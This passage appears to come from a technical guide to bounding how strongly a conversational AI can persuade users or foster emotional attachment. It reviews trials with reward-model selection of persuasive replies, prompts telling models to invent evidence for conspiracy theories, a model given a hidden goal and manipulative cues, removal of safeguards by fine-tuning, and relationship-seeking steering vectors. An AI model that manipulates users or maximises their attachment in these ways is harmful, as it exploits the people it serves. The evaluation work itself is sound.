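In the invented trial of 2,000 people, the share scoring above 50 rose from 50% to 56%. Half would have scored above 50 anyway, so the chatbot could persuade only the other half. It persuaded 6 out of every 50 of them, a persuasion rate of 12%. If 90% had already agreed, the same 6-percentage-point increase would have meant a persuasion rate of 60%. A small average effect can therefore include a large effect on the people who didn't already agree.

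The result depends heavily on the no-backlash assumption, that the message turns nobody away. Without it, the invented trial is also compatible with a persuasion rate of 100%. In every 100 people, all 50 opponents might have changed their minds while 44 of the 50 supporters went the other way, leaving 56 in favour. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) shows that data on the two groups cannot narrow such a range further without another assumption. A developer who reports a small average effect has therefore not shown that few people changed their minds.

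The range also widens if researchers don't know who received the message. Jun and Lee reanalysed an experiment that offered randomly chosen people a free subscription to *The Washington Post* and later asked whether they had voted for the Democratic candidate for governor. Using records of who regularly read a newspaper, they found that the persuasion rate lay between 7% and 63%. Without those records, the upper bound was 100%. DellaVigna and Kaplan's original formula gave an impossible 110%, because it combines an effect on people who read only when offered the subscription with the share of non-supporters in the whole group. If the company offers its assistant to random people without recording who uses it, the trial will provide no upper bound on the persuasion rate below 100%.

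An effect can sometimes be bounded without random assignment. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, used surveys around 56 televised election debates in seven countries. They compared people interviewed before a debate with others interviewed after it, counting how many in each group later voted as they had said they would. They assumed that a debate never makes a voter less settled, and that people interviewed later, closer to the election, would be at least as settled even without the debate. Under these assumptions, the difference between the groups is an upper bound on the debate's effect. The persuasion rate, which includes helping undecided people make up their minds, was at most about 3%.

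The company could apply this reasoning to people who already use an earlier version of its assistant. Suppose 58% of them support a policy that the assistant's answers favour, compared with 52% of non-users. If the assistant turned nobody against the policy, and users were at least as favourable as non-users to begin with, it persuaded at most 6/48 = 12.5% of the users who would not otherwise have supported the policy. If users started out less favourable, the rate could be higher. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that, with neither assumption, the range of average effects consistent with the data is as wide as the outcome scale, here 100 percentage points.

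### Worst-case bounds for missing people

Even a randomised trial loses people before the final survey. Chen and colleagues followed up 3,412 of their 5,198 participants after five weeks, so 34.4% were missing. They report that support for the tuition policy was still about 5 percentage points higher at that point among people who had received a persuasive message. Those who stayed may differ from those who left. For example, chatbot users who found the conversation annoying might have ignored the second survey.

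Worst-case bounds fill in the missing answers with the most extreme values possible. The statistician William Cochran tried this on surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the ranges were too wide. The economist Charles Manski later applied it to cause and effect. The calculation below is for a 5-point effect and assumes that the same share of people dropped out of both groups.

- The people who stayed contribute 0.656 × 5 = 3.3 points to the overall effect.
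- At the upper extreme, every missing person in the persuasion group supports the policy and every missing person in the placebo group opposes it. This adds 34.4 points, for a total of about +38.
- At the lower extreme the answers are reversed, which subtracts 34.4 points and gives about −31.

The width of this range is the sum of the shares missing from the two groups. Recruiting ten times as many participants would shrink a confidence interval but leave this range unchanged. Keeping more participants in the trial would narrow it. To get an upper end of no more than 10 points from the same 5-point result, the company could lose at most about 5% of participants, even before allowing for sampling error. For the immediate result in the trial by Chen and colleagues, only 0.2% of the placebo group and at most 2.3% of either chatbot group were missing, so the worst-case range is no more than 2.5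 points wide.

Additional assumptions narrow the five-week range, but by very different amounts.

| Assumption about the people who dropped out | Possible overall effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −31 to +38 |
| The conversation lowered nobody's support | +3 to +38 |
| In each group, their support was within 10 points of that of people who stayed | −2 to +12 |
| The conversation lowered nobody's support, and moved them no more on average than people who stayed | +3 to +5 |
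| Dropping out was unrelated to support | +5 |

The no-backlash assumption raises only the lower end, so a developer who needs an upper bound has to assume a limit on how far the missing people could have moved. Researchers who analyse only the people who stayed are making the assumption in the last row. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* uses simulated trials to show that the result is correct on average if the assumption holds, but biased if dropping out is related to the outcome. A better option may be to pay a random sample of the missing people to answer. If 90% of that sample replied, the unknown share would fall from 34.4% to about 3.4%, with some additional sampling error.

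Another common method, Lee bounds, assumes that the treatment affects dropout in only one direction. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, 32.1% of the placebo group and about 34.7% of the chatbot groups were missing after five weeks. If talking with the chatbot made some people leave but kept nobody who would otherwise have left, then 3.8% of the placebo group's respondents would have left if they had talked with the chatbot. Nobody knows which respondents these are, so the analyst calculates the effect twice, once with that many supporters removed from the placebo group and once with that many opponents removed. If support was 50% in the placebo group and 55% in the chatbot group, the effect lies between 3 and 7 percentage points.

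This much narrower range applies only to people who would have answered the second survey in either group, and it widens when dropout differs greatly between the groups. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, had to remove 29.3% of the control group for one task. The share of participants who reached a score of 20 had risen by 15 points, but the bounds ran from −10 to +31. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) points out that the standard calculation is also invalid if researchers randomise within blocks of participants and treat a different share of each block.

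Worst-case bounds can still settle a question when the effect is large. Batista and Griffiths also tested their theory on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind a series of numbers. Their confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale when a chatbot chose examples to fit their guess, and fell by 56.8 when the examples were random. The final rating was missing for 1.8% of the first group and 16.1% of the second. Even if the confidence of everyone with a missing rating had moved 100 points in the direction that narrowed the gap, the groups would still differ by about 39 points. The way the chatbot chose its examples therefore strongly affected participants, although a short number puzzle may be a poor guide to beliefs they care about.

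### Emotional attachment and mental illness

The prosecutor-and-judge model excludes any speaker who changes what the listener wants, as a companion chatbot may. If a user dreads losing the chatbot's approval, she may give up a friendship or stay online all night without changing her mind about any fact. Her attachment involves no prior or threshold to put into the formula, so the p/t limit does not apply to it. Chandra and colleagues also note that their model covers only beliefs and leaves out symptoms such as social withdrawal.

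The formula gives a misleading answer for delusions because it assumes that users weigh evidence correctly. Suppose each of the company's 100 million users thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they have been chosen to deliver a secret message to humanity. The p/t limit would allow at most 200 of them, on average, to reach 50% confidence. But a delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it, so the people whom the psychiatric bound is meant to protect are those who don't weigh evidence correctly.

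Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about how people think, so they can cover psychiatric emergencies as well as votes. But they are too wide to be useful for rare outcomes. If the company lost track of 1% of its users, the worst case would be that the assistant had caused an episode in all of them, or 1,000 per 100,000 users. To support a limit of one additional episode per 100,000 with such a bound, the company would have to learn what happened to all but one user in every 100,000.

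The method also needs an outcome with a highest possible value, such as a score on a 0–100 scale of attachment. When an outcome has no maximum, such as the number of messages a person sends to a chatbot, researchers sometimes substitute the largest value they have observed. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) did this for the value of households' farm animals, replacing missing answers with values from $0 to about $59,300. A company that did the same for hours of use or messages sent would assume that no one with missing data was a heavier user than the heaviest it had observed.

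## Measuring the largest effect of a single conversation

The effect a human expert can have is no longer an upper bound for AI, and the theoretical limits hold only if users know how the speaker chooses what to say. For the belief claim, the company can measure the effect by having its assistant argue with volunteers and recording how much their beliefs change. Because the claim assumes a client who wants the strongest possible effect, the company should test the most persuasive version of the assistant it can build.

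### The steps of a trial

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. Their procedure is now the usual one:

1. Recruit adults from an online panel that pays people to take part in research.
2. Ask each person to rate three statements about one issue from 0 to 100, and to explain the answer.
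3. Assign people at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group.
4. Let the person and the model exchange between two and ten messages each. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average.
5. Ask for the same ratings again and compare the averages of the two groups.
6. Debrief the participants, and contact some of them later to see how much of the change remains.

The ratings in step 2 make the result more precise, because much of the variation in people's final answers existed before the conversation. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance in the second. In the invented trial of 2,000 people, this would reduce the standard error from 1.12 points to 0.67 and the one-sided 95% bound from 5.8 points to 5.1.

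In the contests with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a subject unrelated to politics. The difference between the groups therefore excludes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot or answering the same question twice. Costello and colleagues had no such group in their experiments on conspiracy theories, because earlier work had found almost no change in belief after unrelated chats. They instead compared each person's belief before and after the conversation. If belief would have drifted up by 2 points without any persuasion, the effect of arguing for a theory was 11.6 points instead of the measured 13.6, and the effect of arguing against it was 14.1 instead of 12.1. The company's claim specifies a comparison with people who discussed an unrelated topic, so testing it requires a control group that has a neutral chat.

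### Making the model push as hard as it can

The main tools of maximum elicitation are the instructions that evaluators give the model and additional training.

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions for a model. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points. The best instructions, which told it to supply facts and evidence, raised the effect by 27%, to 10.6 points. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing, the most successful human method, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive. An evaluator who had tested only deep canvassing would therefore have set the bound too low.

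Post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, can add further to the effect. The researchers tried two kinds aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. The other method used a reward model, a second program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models, and made a small one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter. The largest gain from post-training in the study was 51%.

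Giving the model a participant's views, and in some versions also their age, education and party, raised the effect by only 0.4 points on average. This weakens the argument that AI will persuade people mainly by knowing about them, although a short questionnaire reveals much less than months of chat history would.

To estimate the effect of using everything at once, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, instructions and training would work best. They then measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects, using data not used to make the predictions. This avoids selecting a result because chance inflated it, which happened with the largest estimate among the campaign experiments. The effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed with the position at first. If answers have a standard deviation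 of 25 points, as in the invented trial, 500 conversations give a standard error of about 1.1 and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 17.7 for the average effect.

Refusals can hide the largest effect a model could have. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four commercial models to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 with GPT-5.2, because that model followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory. This result shows that a safeguard worked, but doesn't measure how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if someone got around it. The researchers had checked this for GPT-4o by testing a version whose safeguards they had removed through further training. It was about as persuasive as the ordinary version, which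 had almost never refused.

Even occasional refusals lower the average effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promoting a theory raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, down from 11.9. But the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those. In the rest, the average rise must have been (4.6 + 0.148 × 14.4)/0.852, or about 7.9 points. Evaluators should report both the 4.6 and the 7.9, along with how often the model argued for the theory. The 7.9 may still overstate the effect of full compliance, since the model probably refused most often on the theories that were hardest to defend.

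Being truthful does not seem to reduce the largest effect an assistant can have on people's views about ordinary political issues. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. A likely reason is that both sides of a policy debate can find plenty of true evidence, whereas most of the conspiracy theories were false and had little true evidence to support them.

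### Contests with expert persuaders

Another way to test elicitation is to check whether any human can persuade better than the model. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, whom they randomly matched with an AI model or a human persuader. Participants did not know which they had. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

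| Human persuaders | Their effect (points, against a neutral chat) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The highest estimate for any human was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9.

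The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, it did as well as the coached debaters (95% interval for the difference: −1.7 to +1.6 points), and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. The AI therefore seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information, but the experiment cannot show how much length and speed each contributed because the researchers restricted both at once.

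A developer could reduce the effect by making replies shorter and slower, which lowered it by 4.2 points, but this would also make an assistant less useful. The effect could be larger in longer conversations. The conversations in this study lasted a median of 14 minutes and had about six exchanges, so the AI wrote roughly 1,800 words. The company's claim covers conversations of up to 30 minutes, in which a person could read 7,500 words. In the contests, each tripling of the number of claims was associated with a rise of about 4 points. If that pattern continued, a half-hour conversation with three times as many claims would have an effect about 4 points larger than the one measured. The company should therefore let its test conversations run for the full half hour.

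### Why an apparent ceiling on written messages did not hold

The importance of quantity also explains why an earlier limit failed. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 25,982 Americans, most of whom first read a message of 150 to 250 words written by one of 24 language models or by a human. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, and every tenfold increase in size added about 2.9. The researchers described this as sharply diminishing returns, because each further gain of that size requires a model ten times as large. The finding became widely known in 2025, when the study appeared in a journal.

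The researchers inferred a ceiling of about 12 points because larger models seemed to do better only by more reliably writing coherent messages that argued for the assigned side. The best models already did this every time, so making models larger could not improve their reliability. The diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling, since a logarithm never stops rising.

That reasoning applied to a short text, which has room for only a few claims. In a conversation, a model can keep adding evidence and answer objections. In the *Levers* experiments, GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by 9.0 in conversation, while the newer GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 and 10.5. Both models could already write a coherent message on the right side of an issue. The 2024 study also didn't train its models to persuade. A fully optimised chatbot later moved people by 15.9 points, about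 a third more than the supposed ceiling, though the comparison is rough because the countries and issues differed.

In an earlier, smaller trial, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This result does not set an upper bound of zero on the added effect of conversation, because the upper end of a small trial's confidence interval can be well above zero.

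### Projecting to a stronger model

A company may want a bound before it has finished the model. One method is to measure the effects of many existing models and continue the trend. Researchers usually express a model's scale as its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into pre-training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 17 models and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute. A curve did not predict the results any better. The line gives

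effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C/C₀)

where C is the new model's compute, C₀ is that of the leading models of early 2025, and 10.6 points is the effect of those models. For a model with 100 times the compute, the logarithm is 2, so the predicted gain is 3.2 points and the predicted effect 13.8. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 2.13, which puts the effect between 12.7 and 14.9 if the starting value is exact.

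The gain from persuasion training comes on top of this, and the study offers several values for it.

| Assumed gain from post-training | Predicted effect (points) | With the upper end of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain of commercial models from a reward model (+0.6 points) | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| Difference between two versions of GPT-4o with the same compute (+3.5 points) | 17.3 | 18.4 |
| Largest proportional gain in the study (+51%) | 20.8 | 22.4 |

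A best estimate would be close to the figure in the first or second row. For an upper bound, the company should use the third row's figure of about 22 points, because it cannot show that its assistant would gain less from training than the model that gained the most in the study.

The slope is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes largely from small open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models alone, the slope was 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so greater scale might not have made them more persuasive at all. GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models that were probably much larger. Pre-training compute also excludes post-training, which could make a model far more persuasive without changing that figure. The projection is useful for planning, but the company should replace the projection with a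 trial once the model exists.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds

The trials described so far measure efficacy, not propensity (how often the model tries to manipulate). That is enough for the belief claim, because the client's instructions determine how often the model tries. Under default settings, a developer also wants to know how often the model manipulates without being told to. If propensity predicted efficacy, developers could count manipulative phrases in transcripts and skip most trials.

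Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For a second group, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive. A third group read slanted information cards instead of talking to the model.

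In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulation cues when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Rates per reply understate how many people encounter manipulation. In a conversation with five replies, the shortest the researchers allowed, an 8.8% rate would expose 37% of people to at least one cue if the cues occurred independently. The true share is probably lower, because cues tend to cluster in the same conversations.

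The first version used cues more than three times as often, but it was no better at changing beliefs about policy. In the investment task, it strengthened existing beliefs in more people but did not get more people to switch sides or stake money. It made more people switch sides only in the health task. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. These correlations may not show the cues' effects, since the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. Counting cues cannot replace a trial, but it is still worth doing because manipulation that fails is a fault in a product and may succeed with someone else.

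### Beliefs and actions

Participants lose nothing by moving a slider, so some trials also ask them to give up time or money. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* asked participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address, and counted only those who completed the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

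A bound on belief does not cover actions such as signing a petition. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first petition experiment, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. With only 15 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. But the two effects also seem to have occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A campaign could therefore gain many signatures while average agreement hardly changed.

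A conversation can also change people's beliefs more than their actions. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for one raised that share by at most 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance, even though private beliefs had moved about equally far in both directions. People may be more careful about what they say in public. All these actions were low-stakes, and nobody has shown that a single conversation could produce a large donation or a change of medical treatment at similar rates.

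### The choice of topic and country

In the experiments that drew the most attention, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for election candidates in three countries (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

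*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the average effect of political advertisements. That figure would have been too low a bound for other countries. The shifts were about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. Americans may have moved less because they had heard more about the two candidates before the experiment began. Kalla and Broockman attribute small campaign effects to voters already having a party label to go by, which does not explain the difference, since Canadian and Polish voters have party labels too.

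The DeepMind study supports the same conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues made 24 comparisons between India and one of the two Western countries and found a significant difference in 22 of them. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen a belief about policy or health but more likely to act, so an analyst cannot multiply an American result by a fixed factor to get an Indian one.

The effect also varies between issues within one country, and a client will choose the issue. In the 2024 study of written messages, the average effect across issues was 5.8 points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.5), and the effect varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Taking both sources of uncertainty into account, the one-sided 95% bound for an issue picked at random is about 10 points. If the effect of conversations varies between issues by the same amount, the company has to add nearly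 4 points to its projected 22, which gives about 26 for a conversation of roughly ten minutes in the UK. It cannot calculate an allowance for other countries this way because researchers have tested too few of them, so it would have to run the trial in its largest markets and use the highest result.

### Paid volunteers and the people behind the average

The participants in these trials were paid volunteers, so they were probably more attentive than ordinary users. The results therefore probably overestimate everyday effects, but this matters less for an upper bound. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could have stopped after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they continued for seven. When Hackenburg and colleagues weighted the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. However, weighting cannot correct for traits the researchers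 did not measure, such as willingness to discuss politics with strangers.

The bound can also be too low if participants know that the AI will try to persuade them, as they did in the voter experiments (Nature Asia, 2025). A client outside the laboratory could hide this intent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive with those who had reason to think it was politically biased. If suspicion protects people, a trial that warns them will understate what a concealed persuader could do. The company could tell participants only that they will talk with an AI about politics, and explain the purpose afterwards.

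Every figure so far is an average, which is the most serious gap for a product with 100 million users. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguing for a theory and arguing against it had average effects of similar size. But arguing against it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. Some people answer the same question very differently even when nothing has happened in between, so the experiment would have needed a control group to show how many of these large changes the conversation caused.

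The same researchers looked for traits that predicted how easily people were persuaded. In the most easily persuaded quarter of participants, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 39 points, compared with 18 in the least easily persuaded quarter. People who trusted AI changed their views more, and people who used it often changed theirs less. An assistant's regular users are likely to have both traits, so the company cannot tell from these results whether they would be easier or harder to persuade than the volunteers. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

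A trial can bound how often a large effect occurs if the effect is fairly common. In that first experiment, 7% of the people who heard arguments for their theory moved by at least 40 points. If that group was half of the 1,092 participants, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is about 9%. A group of that size would have only a 5% chance of including even one case of an effect that occurs in one person in 10,000.

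## Measuring repeated exposure and emotional attachment

Each persuasion trial lasted one conversation, but the company's psychiatric claim covers a year of ordinary use. Emotional attachment also tends to form over many conversations. An effect too small to detect after one conversation could become large or stay small, depending on how much of it remains when the next conversation begins.

Suppose each daily conversation adds 0.1 points to a user's score on a 100-point attachment scale, and a fixed share of the accumulated effect remains from one day to the next.

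| Share remaining each day | After 1 day | After 28 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 2.8 | 36.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A one-day trial would give the same result in all three cases. A four-week trial might identify the case in the bottom row, but the other two differ by only 0.3 points by then, less than the standard error of a trial with 2,000 people. After a year they differ by 27 points. Real users may not follow any of these paths.

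### How a dose-response trial works

Pharmacologists give groups of people different amounts of a drug and plot the response against the dose. Researchers can do the same with a chatbot by varying the intensity of a behaviour, such as warmth. They check that people notice the difference between the settings, assign each participant to one setting at random, and keep it fixed for weeks. They measure attachment and mental health before, during and after the trial. To separate the effect of intensity from the effect of repeated use, they also need other participants who use the chatbot only once at the same settings.

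The most detailed trial of this kind is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user through behavior such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things or disclosing more about itself over time. They set this strength, or dose, with a steering vector. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed list added to them partway through the calculation to change the style of the reply. Written instructions would have been unreliable because a participant can ask a chatbot to behave differently.

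The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and applied it to the open model Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths. At 0 the model behaved as usual. At +1 they added the whole vector, and at −1 they subtracted it, which made the model cold and formal. When simulated users asked for a change of style, models following written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models moved by less than 0.25. In a calibration study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, with little loss of coherence.

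Raising the vector's strength from −1.5 to +1.5 also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37% to 89%. Participants at the higher strengths therefore used a chatbot that was both warmer and more sycophantic, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and returned about a month later. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned the strength, the subject (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The daily conversations were finished by 91% of those who began them, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

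In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (the two positive strengths) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People had grown used to the relationship-seeking versions (habituation) and had come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. A developer who chose between versions after one conversation would have overestimated how much users would enjoy the relationship-seeking one a month later.

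Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over, the researchers' measure of separation distress. Ratings were 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the model.

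Because people may exaggerate on a questionnaire, the researchers also told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. After the month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group did so. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session or four-week study, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

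The two studies can be used to test whether a bound from one session would have held. The upper bounds below are approximate one-sided 95% limits calculated from the published p-values.

| Effect of relationship-seeking (0–100 scale) | After one session | Upper bound from one session | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 1.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious or has feelings | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

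Both bounds would have been too low after only a month of short conversations.

The attachment brought no measurable benefit to mental health. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). For the average participant, these intervals rule out all but a very small harm over four weeks. But because the comparison is between chatbots, it can't detect an effect that all the versions shared. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy.

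The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their separation distress rose while their liking for the model fell. This share was about 9 percentage points higher among people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version than among those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding version, or one additional person in every 11. The published figures imply an upper bound of about 16 points for this difference.

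Before the trial, 8% of participants already used AI weekly for companionship or emotional support. If 8 million of the company's users did so, and the assistant affected them as the warm versions affected participants, about 700,000 more would show this pattern, with an upper bound of about 1.3 million. Even a slight rise in sadness combined with a slight fall in liking put someone in this group, so the estimate is not a count of people with an addiction.

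### When the strongest setting does not have the strongest effect

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a strength of 0.5. At 1.0, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood or displays intense emotion may seem false in a similar way.

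The shape of this curve matters when setting an upper bound. Suppose attachment averages 44 points at the default setting, 48 at a strength of 0.5 and 43 at 1.0. A company that tested only the default and 1.0 would conclude that warmth slightly reduces attachment, and would miss the 4-point increase at 0.5, a setting it might well release. Evaluators elicit maximum persuasion by telling the model to push as hard as it can, but to elicit maximum attachment they have to test several intensities and find the one that affects people most.

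Testing five strengths reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a narrow peak could fall between two of the settings. A company could start with a coarse set of strengths, then add more around the highest result. It should then measure the effect at the chosen setting in new participants, so that chance does not inflate the result.

Current models are close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at a strength of about 0.28. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale, and a full unit of steering corresponded to about 2.4 points. At that pace, the median model would reach 0.5 in about seven months. This projection is rough because language models did the scoring, but it suggests that a developer cannot assume a slightly warmer successor is harmless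 just because extreme warmth puts people off.

### Randomised effects and correlations with heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes whichever group they were in.

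The link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use the chatbot more, or a bad month may cause both. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a companion study that analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed users. A study of that size can include much heavier use than a trial, but it can't separate these explanations either.

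Adjusting a trial's results for something the treatment affects can undo the benefit of randomisation. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people using voice were less lonely than those using text, after adjusting for time spent. But the voices themselves led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, against 4.4 with text), so the adjustment compared typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice will look beneficial even if it has no effect. The revised paper reports no significant differences between the groups.

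The trial also provides little evidence about heavy exposure. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a larger French trial that did include a comparison group. One group was asked to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 adults in total, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The group assigned to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. With about 6,000 people in each group, even a difference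 of 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so these effects may be small.

That design measures the effect of being asked to talk to an AI, which is smaller than the effect of talking to it if some people ignore the request. Suppose loneliness is 0.05 standard deviations higher in the assigned group than in the control group, and 60% of the assigned group hold daily personal conversations with the AI, compared with 10% of the control group. If the request affects loneliness only through these conversations, the effect on the people who changed their behaviour is 0.05/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10 standard deviations. The company should apply the same correction to its upper bound, and it should log use, because people may misreport whether they complied.

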